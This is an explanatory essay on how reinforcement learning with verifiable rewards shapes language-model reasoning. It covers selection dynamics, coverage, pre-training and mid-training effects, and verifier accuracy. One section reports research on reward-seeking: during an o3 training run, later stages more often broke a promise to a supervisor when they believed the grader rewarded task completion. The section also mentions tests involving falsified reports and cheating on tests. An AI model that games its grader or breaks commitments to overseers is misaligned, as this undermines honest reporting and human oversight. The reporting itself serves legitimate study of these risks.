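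The first sum is the average advantage under the new shares. The other is the KL divergence from the old shares, and the step size $\eta$ sets how cheap it is to move. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p'(s)$ is zero, with a constant $\lambda$ to make the shares add up to one:

$$A(s)-\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{p'(s)}{p(s)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

Solving for $p'(s)$ gives

$$p'(s)=\frac{p(s)\,e^{\eta A(s)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\eta A(u)}}$$

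The new share is proportional to the old share times the exponential of step size times advantage.

Suppose a model works step by step in 10% of rollouts and succeeds in 60% of those. In the other 90%, it guesses and succeeds 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, so step-by-step work has an advantage of 0.36 and guessing has −0.04. (These advantages omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) The gap between them is always 0.4, so each update multiplies the odds of step-by-step work (its share divided by the share of guessing) by $e^{0.4\eta}$. With $\eta=0.5$, that factor is 1.22, and the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1 after $\ln 9/0.2$, or about 11, updates.

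| Updates | Share of step-by-step work | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 23% | 29% |
| 11 | 50% | 40% |
| 22 | 90% | 56% |
| 33 | 99% | 60% |

Dividing by the standard deviation would speed this up, to about five updates for equal shares.

The better strategy must already occur, because the rule multiplies old shares and zero times anything is zero. A very small share is also a bigger obstacle than the formula suggests. Under the exponential rule, a strategy that starts at one rollout in 10,000 catches up after 46 updates. But a plain policy gradient gets information about a strategy only when the model samples it. If the model has one adjustable score per strategy, the logarithm of the odds rises by $2p(1-p)\times 0.4\eta$ per update instead of $0.4\eta$, where $p$ is the current share of the better strategy. This makes a large difference when $p$ is small:

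| Starting share | Updates to reach 50%, exponential rule | Updates to reach 50%, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | about 33 |
| 1% | 23 | about 270 |
| 0.01% | 46 | about 25,000 |

Even these figures use expected rewards, which leave out random variation in sampling. When step-by-step solutions make up 10% of rollouts, 43% of groups of eight contain none.

The example also assumes that the strategies themselves don't improve, so accuracy can't pass 60%, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 grew fivefold. Selection can explain some of that growth if it also acts on smaller pieces of behaviour. Suppose three separate habits each help a little and each appear in 10% of rollouts. If they occur independently, all three appear together in one rollout in 1,000. Once training has raised each habit to 90%, they appear together in 73% of rollouts. This requires each habit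 to be useful by itself. If a habit helps only when the other two are present, selection has very little to reinforce at the start.

### Do correct chains of thought win?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply this kind of argument to correct and incorrect chains of thought. They count a chain as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $p_c$ be the share of correct chains, $\alpha$ the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for an incorrect chain. For large groups, the expected GRPO advantages are

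$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{correct chain}]=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{incorrect chain}]=\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, correct chains have a positive expected advantage and incorrect chains a negative one. With the numbers from the two-strategy example ($p_c=0.1$, $\alpha=0.6$, $\beta=0.2$), the values are +0.84 and −0.09.

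The proof assumes that groups are large enough for stable estimates and contain both successes and failures, but the direction of the push doesn't require large groups. In a group of any size, a right answer never gets a negative advantage and a wrong answer never gets a positive one. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, chains that succeed more often than average must get a positive advantage on average. A small group makes the push weaker and noisier. On a question with a pass rate of 1%, all 16 rollouts in a group fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

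The other assumption, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence, is that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This is very plausible for most free-form mathematics, since a valid derivation usually ends in the right answer and a faulty one usually doesn't. The size of the gap also matters, because when it is small, the reward does little to favor correct chains. Guessing keeps $\beta$ high on multiple-choice questions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may be close together on the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found that the answer hardly depended on the written reasoning.

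The gap can also close during training. Wen and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to rise and $\beta$ to fall as the model improves, and they conclude that $p_c$ "increases monotonically". However, selection also operates among the incorrect chains, where it keeps the ones that get the right answer anyway. Suppose a model uses sound derivations in 10% of rollouts, and these succeed 90% of the time because long derivations contain occasional slips. In another 10% it uses an invalid shortcut that happens to fit the training questions and succeeds 95% of the time. The remaining 80% are guesses, which succeed 10% of the time. The exponential rule with $\eta=0.5$ gives:

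| Updates | Sound derivations | Shortcut | Guesses | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 38% | 62% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0.95 |

At the start $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is only 0.19, so the theorem applies and the share of sound derivations quadruples. But by update 20 the guesses have disappeared, nearly all the remaining incorrect chains use the shortcut, and $\beta$ has overtaken $\alpha$. From then on GRPO favours incorrect reasoning. The theorem correctly gives the direction of the push at a given moment, but doesn't guarantee that it stays the same. How often real training runs reverse like this depends on how many such shortcuts the training questions allow. In the run that Wen and colleagues examined, though, a language model that judged the chains found more correct reasoning after training.

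Wen and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages. They think even a strong base model doesn't start with $\alpha$ near 1 and $\beta$ near 0, so developers often need to fine-tune it on well-reasoned examples first. They also think this training differs fundamentally from older reinforcement learning on games such as Go, where every legal move is valid and the soundness of the reasoning isn't a separate question.

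The proof doesn't depend on that difference, because the only fact about reasoning it uses is the inequality between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formulas still hold if we replace "correct" with "long", "confident" or "written in two languages". GRPO reinforces any property that correlates with higher reward on the training questions, whether or not it causes the higher reward.

### A task where the whole course of training can be worked out

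Wen and colleagues' theorem assumes a model that already produces some complete, correct reasoning chains. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a task simple enough to prove how a model gets from unreliable single steps to a reliable method.

The model receives a scrambled list of arrows that link numbered points into two separate chains of $n$ points each. It also receives a starting point on one of the chains and has to name the last point of that chain. It can write other points first, and the rollout ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, so guessing between the two ends would score 50% on average.

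A model that has to answer immediately can't solve this task in general. A transformer, the kind of network used for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a transformer able to solve every version of the task in one step could also solve a problem that computer scientists widely believe to be beyond shallow circuits, which would make the complexity classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ equal. The same holds if the model may write any fixed number of intermediate steps, so the number of steps has to grow with the problem.

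If there is no limit on how much the model can write, a single layer is enough. At each step, the model finds the arrow leaving the current point and writes the point it leads to.

But other methods get just as much reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that usually steps backwards, sometimes forwards, and almost never jumps to the other chain. It can be made to wander up and down for any length of time before it reaches the correct end. This model also scores almost 100%, because the reward depends only on the final point and doesn't penalize length.

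Training nevertheless finds the direct method because of the mistakes the model makes at the start. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume that the untrained model slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones and has a noticeable chance of jumping between chains. After a jump to a point at a clearly different distance from the end, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain, so it has a 50% chance of earning the reward. In a simplified version where every step carries a 5% risk of such a jump, a ten-step route avoids jumps 60% of the time, and half of the remaining rollouts succeed by luck, for a total of 80%. A wandering route of 40 steps avoids jumps only 13% of the time and succeeds 56% of the time. While the model is still unreliable, shorter routes earn more reward because they have fewer chances to jump. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that under these conditions the policy gradient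 makes forward steps more likely and backward steps and jumps less likely.

Whereas GRPO's length bias makes wrong answers longer, the outcome reward here leads the model to take fewer unnecessary steps, even though it doesn't directly penalize them. This effect fades as the model makes fewer mistakes, and the reward would do little to shorten the reasoning of a model that took unnecessary steps from the start but reliably reached the right answer.

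### Why easy questions are necessary

The risk of a jump also explains why hard questions alone don't work. Suppose an update lowers the risk from 20% to 19% per step. On an easy question that needs three steps, the success rate rises from 75.6% to 76.6%. On a question that needs 50 steps, it rises by about 0.0006 percentage points, because nearly every rollout jumps at some point and ends in a coin toss. The same improvement in the model is therefore too small to detect in the reward on the hard question.

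About half the rollouts on the hard question earn a reward, so GRPO would compute nonzero advantages for every group, unlike in the familiar case where every rollout in a group fails. But those advantages would be almost unrelated to how well the model took its steps.

Ran-Milo and colleagues turn this into two theorems. If a fixed share of the training questions start within a constant number of steps of the end, the training time needed for reliable forward steps grows no faster than $n^2$. If every training question needs at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. (The positive theorem also excludes questions of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this only reflects their method of proof, because their experiments worked with such questions included.)

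Practice on short questions carries over to long ones because the model uses the same rule at every point on the chain. This shared rule follows from the setting, which has a single layer, simplified attention and a symmetrical starting state. In a large language model, a step in a long solution may require something that short solutions never do. Simulations without most of the mathematical simplifications gave the same main results on the chain task. The initial preference for forward steps still matters, because training amplifies a tendency that is already there, as in the two-strategy example.

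Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained larger models on systems of arithmetic equations. Each equation defines one variable in terms of others, and the model has to find the value of a particular variable. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with no special preparation for the task. The other had the same type of architecture but was pre-trained only on worked solutions to simpler versions of the task. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions, at complexity 15 for the Qwen model and 20 for the specially pre-trained one.

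| Questions used in reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Specially pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| only the hardest level | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| all levels, hardest included | 96.2% | 84.77% |
| lower levels only | 91.6% (up to 10) | 78.68% (up to 17) |

Training on exactly the kind of question in the test gave the worst result in both cases. Models whose reinforcement learning used only the hardest level did far worse on that level than models trained only on easier ones. More training might not have helped the first group, since their training loss had levelled off.

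Mixed questions are also more varied, and that variety might have caused the improvement. To check, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed only whether the mixture included easy questions, keeping the number of difficulty levels, the share of hardest questions and the amount of training the same. Easy questions still substantially improved accuracy on hard ones. Training only on very easy questions failed, so the model also needs some harder ones.

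The effect in these results is in the direction the theory predicts, but weaker. Ran-Milo and colleagues write that generalisation fails entirely without simple examples, yet the Qwen model still answered more than half of the hardest questions correctly. The theorem predicts that the model will hardly change from its initial state, so this result is much better than predicted unless the model could already do about that well before training. The likely explanation is that a pre-trained language model makes far fewer mistakes per step than the model in the theorem, so even hard questions give it some usable feedback. A Llama model of similar size showed the same pattern.

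On a version of the task where the relevant variables form a single chain, the efficient method is to trace the chain back from the target and then calculate forwards. A language model classified 100 correct solutions from the trained Qwen model, and 98 used this method. That fits the predicted preference for efficient methods, but because these were all successful solutions produced after training, we can't tell from them alone how much of the preference came from the reward.

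### Where the first good steps come from

All these accounts require a model that sometimes does the right thing before it receives any reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a theory of how training on ordinary text could produce such a model. Its main example is parity, the question of whether a string of $d$ zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity is very hard to learn from strings paired only with answers, because changing any single digit reverses the answer, but it is easy to learn if the training examples include the running result after each digit.

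The paper considers training data in which most examples give only the answer and a few include the running results. Next-token training teaches a model to imitate this mixture. The model usually answers at once, with about half of those answers right, but occasionally it writes out the running results first and is then nearly always right. More pre-training on the same mixture doesn't efficiently raise the model's accuracy, because a model that imitates the data well still answers at once most of the time.

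Under reinforcement learning, the model's mix of long and short solutions no longer has to match the proportions in the data. If long solutions make up 10% of the samples and always succeed, while short ones succeed half the time, the exponential rule with $\eta=0.5$ makes them equally common after nine updates. For a simplified linear model, the paper proves that next-token training combined with reinforcement learning learns parity efficiently as long as the share of long examples isn't exponentially small in $d$.

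The theory also gives a reason for responses to grow during training that doesn't depend on GRPO's division by length. The long solutions are the ones that work, so training reinforces them and the average response gets longer. Both causes may operate in a real run, but only this selection of successful long solutions would make correct answers longer.

### Selection for things other than reasoning

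Since GRPO favours any property that goes with higher reward, developers may get traits they didn't ask for along with the reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings.

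A rough calculation shows why training on varied tasks should favor general habits. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that helps on only one kind gets ten updates. With an advantage gap of 0.4 and a step size of 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. A habit that helps on every kind gets all 1,000 updates, provided that what the model learns on one kind carries over fully to the others. Even with a gap of only 0.02, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real habits carry over only in part, which shrinks the difference, but the general habit could lose much of its advantage and still gain more than the trick.

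Checking one's work is a general habit of this sort, and so is working out what the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) is likely to accept. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning encourages the second habit. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. High scores can't reveal it, because whenever the grader rewards good work, trying to please the grader leads to the same behaviour as trying to do the task well. A model can also earn high rewards without representing the idea of reward.

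To test whether a model follows the preferences of graders or those of users or OpenAI's leadership, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about what each prefers. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles and papers in which graders reward one style of programming while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Comparing how often the two copies use a given style shows whose preference the model follows. They put the information in training documents because a model may discount such a claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

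They applied this to several stages of one OpenAI o3 training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When two other authorities conflicted in the documents, such as users and a fictional EU law, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little during training. So the run didn't simply make the model more responsive to instructions in the documents.

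The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap is more meaningful than the individual percentages, because the documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. At the early stage, both versions broke the promise much less often than the model did before it saw any documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar change on a test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

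The team tested the method on models with known tendencies to check that it measures what it should. gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. The team also trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

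The o3 results come from a single run and don't identify which feature of the training caused the change. They also may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. Shorter or less varied reinforcement learning could explain the difference, in line with Apollo Research's prediction, but a direct comparison would need the o3 training tasks, which OpenAI hasn't published.

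## How much depends on the model before training starts?

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

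Both models went through 250 steps of PPO, with four rollouts per question, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. They started at similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four habits in the models' answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B has over 20 times as many parameters as the small Llama and generally showed these habits more often, but it still showed them less often than Qwen and rarely backtracked.

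Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose. Later in training, it wrote fewer remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until it found the right one. Counting such remarks would therefore miss some of the checking.

### Priming the weaker model

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't establish that the habits caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to teach Llama the habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used specified habits, fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

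| Examples used to prime Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| none | about 30% |
| empty chains of thought | 30–35% |
| placeholder text as long as the real solutions | 30–35% |
| solutions with all four habits | at least as good as Qwen |
| the same habits, but only wrong answers | same as with all four habits above |

The placeholder text made Llama's answers longer but not better, so length alone wasn't enough. Attempts with wrong answers could still teach Llama how to search, because an attempt that tries six combinations, correctly rejects each one and then gives up contains six good examples of checking. The reward could then favour the searches that succeeded.

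After a model was primed with backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining, reinforcement learning made the first two more common and the last two less common. Priming could also do harm. After fine-tuning on empty chains of thought, Qwen stopped using the habits it had started with.

Priming on Countdown solutions might teach a model the game as well as the habits. To rule this out, the researchers took documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and sorted them by whether they contained the four habits. Another model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama matched Qwen after extra pre-training on the set with the habits, but improved little after extra pre-training on the control set without them.

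This is good evidence that the habits cause improvement on Countdown. But the game suits them unusually well, because players mostly try answers and check them, and each check takes only a little arithmetic. Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that such habits may be necessary, which is hard to establish with 250 training steps. A plain policy gradient takes much longer to strengthen a rare strategy than a common one, so a model that rarely backtracks might be learning slowly rather than not at all.

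### Coverage

The general requirement is coverage: the starting model has to give good solutions enough probability for them to turn up in sampling. The pass@k formula gives the share of groups of 16 rollouts that contain at least one success:

| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15%, or about 1 in 7 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 63 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 625 |

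If the model answered every training question correctly only 0.01% of the time, training with 32 questions per step, as in the *DeepSeek-R1* runs, would give one useful group about every 20 steps. Larger groups wouldn't reduce the number of rollouts needed, since a success takes 10,000 rollouts on average however they are grouped.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal definition. Let $\pi$ be a policy that answers well and $\hat\pi$ the pre-trained model. Then

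$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where the question $x$ is drawn at random and the answer $y$ comes from $\pi$. This is the share of good answers that the pre-trained model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so despite the name, a lower value is better. If the good policy writes a certain solution 20% of the time and the pre-trained model 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 2,000. The solution then counts as missing at $N=16$ but not at $N=4{,}000$.

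They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. GRPO updates the model during training, so practice on easier questions can raise the pass rate on questions the model could not solve at the start.

Pre-training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can be misleading about coverage because it is an average. Suppose model A gives every good answer a tenth of the correct probability. Model B is exactly right on 90% of questions but gives good answers to the rest only 1/10,000 of the correct probability. The average natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to assigned probability is 2.3 for A and 0.92 for B, so B has the lower loss. But $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ is zero for A and 10% for B, and B has almost no chance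 of learning from a tenth of the questions. In an experiment on paths through graphs, the average measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

Poor coverage can also lead a model to learn a wrong procedure. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simple setting in which the model must choose the right operation at each step. Reinforcement learning succeeds if the model's initial probability of choosing correctly is high enough. Otherwise, training can settle on a procedure that is wrong but sometimes gets the right answer, like the invalid shortcut in the earlier example.

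### Which pre-training pattern does training amplify?

Developers rarely publish all of their pre-training text, which usually contains several ways of solving the same kind of problem. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore trained models from scratch on public mathematical text and sets of solutions with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses prose. They then ran PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tracked which format the models' answers used.

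In nearly every run, one format took over, usually within the first pass through the questions. The winner wasn't always the one that the starting model used most or did best with:

| Model and added solutions | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
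| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | similar shares; TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion parameters; all three sets | prose rarest; TinyGSM more accurate | prose |

The first row fits the selection account, since the 150-million-parameter models generally did best with TinyGSM. The other two rows don't fit the simple version of that account. The larger model may have improved faster in prose than in code, which would let prose overtake code even though code started ahead. That doesn't explain the second row, where accuracy fell as OpenMathInstruct1 took over, in a run that Zhao and colleagues call a failure. The initial frequency and accuracy of each format are therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

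The pre-training mixture also made a large difference to accuracy. The researchers tested their 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, which is harder than the GSM8K questions used in training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 4.8% to 9.6% for the model with only TinyGSM solutions in its pre-training data, and from 33.4% to 43.8% for the model with all three sets. The gap between the two models was already 29 points before reinforcement learning, which added 5 to 10 points to each.

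### How much earlier exposure is enough?

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how much a model needs to have seen before reinforcement learning starts. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others. This let them set the exact number of operations and use the same structure in different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The models had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens.

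In one experiment, pre-training covered one kind of story fully, with problems of up to 20 operations. A second kind appeared only in the simplest problems, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds at all lengths. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model failed to transfer its skill to those stories. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model evidently needed to know the basic facts of the new setting but could apply longer procedures it had learned elsewhere. (One per cent isn't tiny here, since it comes to about 100 million tokens.)

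The order of steps in the pre-training data can matter, not just their frequency. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained small models on an artificial language in which a rule might shorten "dff" to "b". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for reducing a long string to the right single symbol. Models that had seen many shortening steps in a row learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut. A control model that had seen shortening steps just as often, but less often in succession, didn't develop shortcuts in the same way.

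Reinforcement learning can work early in pre-training if the questions are easy enough. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. On the checkpoint taken after 4 billion tokens, it raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. If every question had a pass rate of 2%, 28% of groups of 16 sampled answers would contain a correct one, which is plenty to learn from. But on some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, training failed with some random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), so chance can decide whether a model with barely enough pre-training learns.

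### Mid-training

Developers can improve the starting point through mid-training. *PRISM* (2026) tested this on six model families. Mid-training raised the average score on six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning added another 8 to 12. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning was much less effective, and most models stayed near zero on AIME. Including science text in the mid-training data also increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 17 to 28 points.

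These gains alone don't show how best to divide compute between the two stages, because the stages use different amounts. Zhang and colleagues compared them under a fixed compute budget. By their formula, one reinforcement learning question with six rollouts takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On problems slightly longer than those in pre-training, single-answer accuracy was highest when reinforcement learning received 20% of the budget, while on much longer problems, 80% was better. Some mid-training still helped on the much longer problems, where combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

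A model without mid-training can nearly match a mid-trained one on the training tasks and still do worse on others. *MidTool* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use software tools. The mid-trained models started with higher rewards and learned faster. The others nearly caught up, but after training they did clearly worse on three tests outside the training environment. From the training reward alone, mid-training would seem mostly to save time.

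It is less clear whether mid-training increases the gain from reinforcement learning or only provides a lasting head start. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model led by 2.0 points on a software engineering test before reinforcement learning and by 2.6 points after 20 GRPO steps. That run was too short to measure any gain from reinforcement learning.

### Knowledge and habits in chess

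In Countdown, Llama could already do the arithmetic but lacked the habits. The chess experiments by Dionisopoulos and colleagues are closer to the opposite case. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed a legal move only 8% of the time. They fine-tuned copies of it on different chess data and then applied reinforcement learning to each.

One dataset contained searches written out in words, including alternative lines, pruning of bad ones and a final comparison. Another, called Best Move, contained only positions and the best move in each, without reasoning. With the same amount of fine-tuning data, the model trained on written searches reached 67% legal moves after reinforcement learning, while the Best Move model reached 93% and its legal moves were also better.

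This can be reconciled with the Countdown result if a model needs both knowledge and ways of using it, and gains most from whichever it lacks. A model that doesn't know how the pieces move can't benefit much from searching. The written searches also contained a lot of stock phrasing. A small model trained on them learned to predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 29% for Best Move, so much of that text taught it little about chess.

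A third dataset, Best Line, gave the next four to six moves by both sides and an estimate of how the position would change. The researchers trained larger versions on Best Move and Best Line, each with a small amount of the other data mixed in:

| Measure | Best Move, before → after | Best Line, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the best of five moves | 29% → 60% | 28% → 57% |
| chooses the worst of five moves when asked to | 33% → 58% | 33% → 62% |
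| moves mentioned in the reasoning that are legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| quality of reasoning, out of 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

The two models looked almost the same before reinforcement learning and ended up about equally accurate, but the Best Move model's written reasoning no longer matched its answers. In one example, it discussed moving the king and the rooks, then moved a pawn. Fine-tuning had taught it to choose a move immediately, so the reward could improve that choice without improving the text before it. The quality scores come from another language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with two human experts, but a drop from 5.0 to 2.2 is large.

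Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that scores, legal references and reasoning quality before reinforcement learning predicted performance afterwards across all their models. Such predictions can fail when models are fine-tuned on different data. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that fine-tuning only on short examples can give a better score before reinforcement learning but often a worse one after it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) instead proposes rewarding the model for agreeing with itself and counting the steps until that reward stops tracking correctness. Models that last longer tend to be better starting points, and the paper reports that the step count predicts trainability better than pass@k.

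### Does reinforcement learning only reveal pre-training?

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so any solution it writes after reinforcement learning was possible before. Taken literally, the claim that reinforcement learning only reveals what pre-training put there is therefore almost trivially true. It becomes interesting only if it means that the starting model could already produce these solutions within a limited number of samples, or that the starting model largely determines the result.

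Some evidence supports the second version. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined problems that a base model solved in fewer than about 10% of samples. Independent reinforcement learning runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. However, other trained checkpoints predicted these gains better than measurements of the base model did, so even if the result is largely fixed in advance, it is hard to predict from the base model. Some of the gains also had little to do with reasoning. One base model often failed to finish with a final answer, and training corrected that.

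Other experiments get different results from the same starting model. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty. None of the four improved pass@128 on problems of the length already covered in pre-training, although single answers became more reliable. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve and which the paper calls the "edge of competence", raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised single-answer accuracy on the longer problems by 4 to 5 points.

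The algorithm's settings can preserve or remove alternative ways of answering the starting model had. When Zhao and colleagues made the KL penalty ten times stronger, their small model kept writing some of its answers in prose. Its single-answer accuracy was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and pass@64 no longer fell.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also kept the questions and the reward the same and changed only how the model learned from its rollouts. One copy used GRPO, and the other used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful rollouts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, but it levelled off and GRPO overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems.

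The reason appears to be that GRPO also uses the failed rollouts. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate everything in the successes, including the invalid step. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the rollouts with the invalid step have a total advantage of 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7, and the step becomes less likely. The models trained by rejection fine-tuning wrote many more invalid shortcuts than those trained by GRPO, which built up a set of valid ones and used them on problems that the pre-trained model hadn't solved in 1,024 attempts.

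## What makes a reward informative?

A starting model that sometimes reasons well still needs a reward that separates its better attempts from its worse ones. Researchers call such a reward informative, but the word covers three different properties. Accuracy is how closely the reward tracks correctness. Spread is how much the rewards differ within a group of rollouts. Density is how many separate signals arrive per rollout or per token. A reward can be strong on one of these and useless on another:

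| Reward | Tracks correctness | Differs within a group | Signals per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect answer check, on a question the model solves half the time | fully | usually | 1 |
| perfect answer check, on a question it almost never solves | fully | rarely | 1 |
| coin flip | not at all | usually | 1 |
| correct mark for each of ten steps | fully | usually | 10 |

### Accuracy

A verifier can reward a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Let the false-positive rate $f_+$ be the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and the false-negative rate $f_-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer earns $1-f_-$ on average and a wrong answer earns $f_+$. The expected gap between them is

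$$J=(1-f_-)-f_+=1-f_+-f_-$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.50.

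A random reward given with probability $q$, regardless of the answer, has $f_+=q$ and $f_-=1-q$. Its $J$ is zero for every $q$, so on average it gives correct and wrong answers the same advantage.

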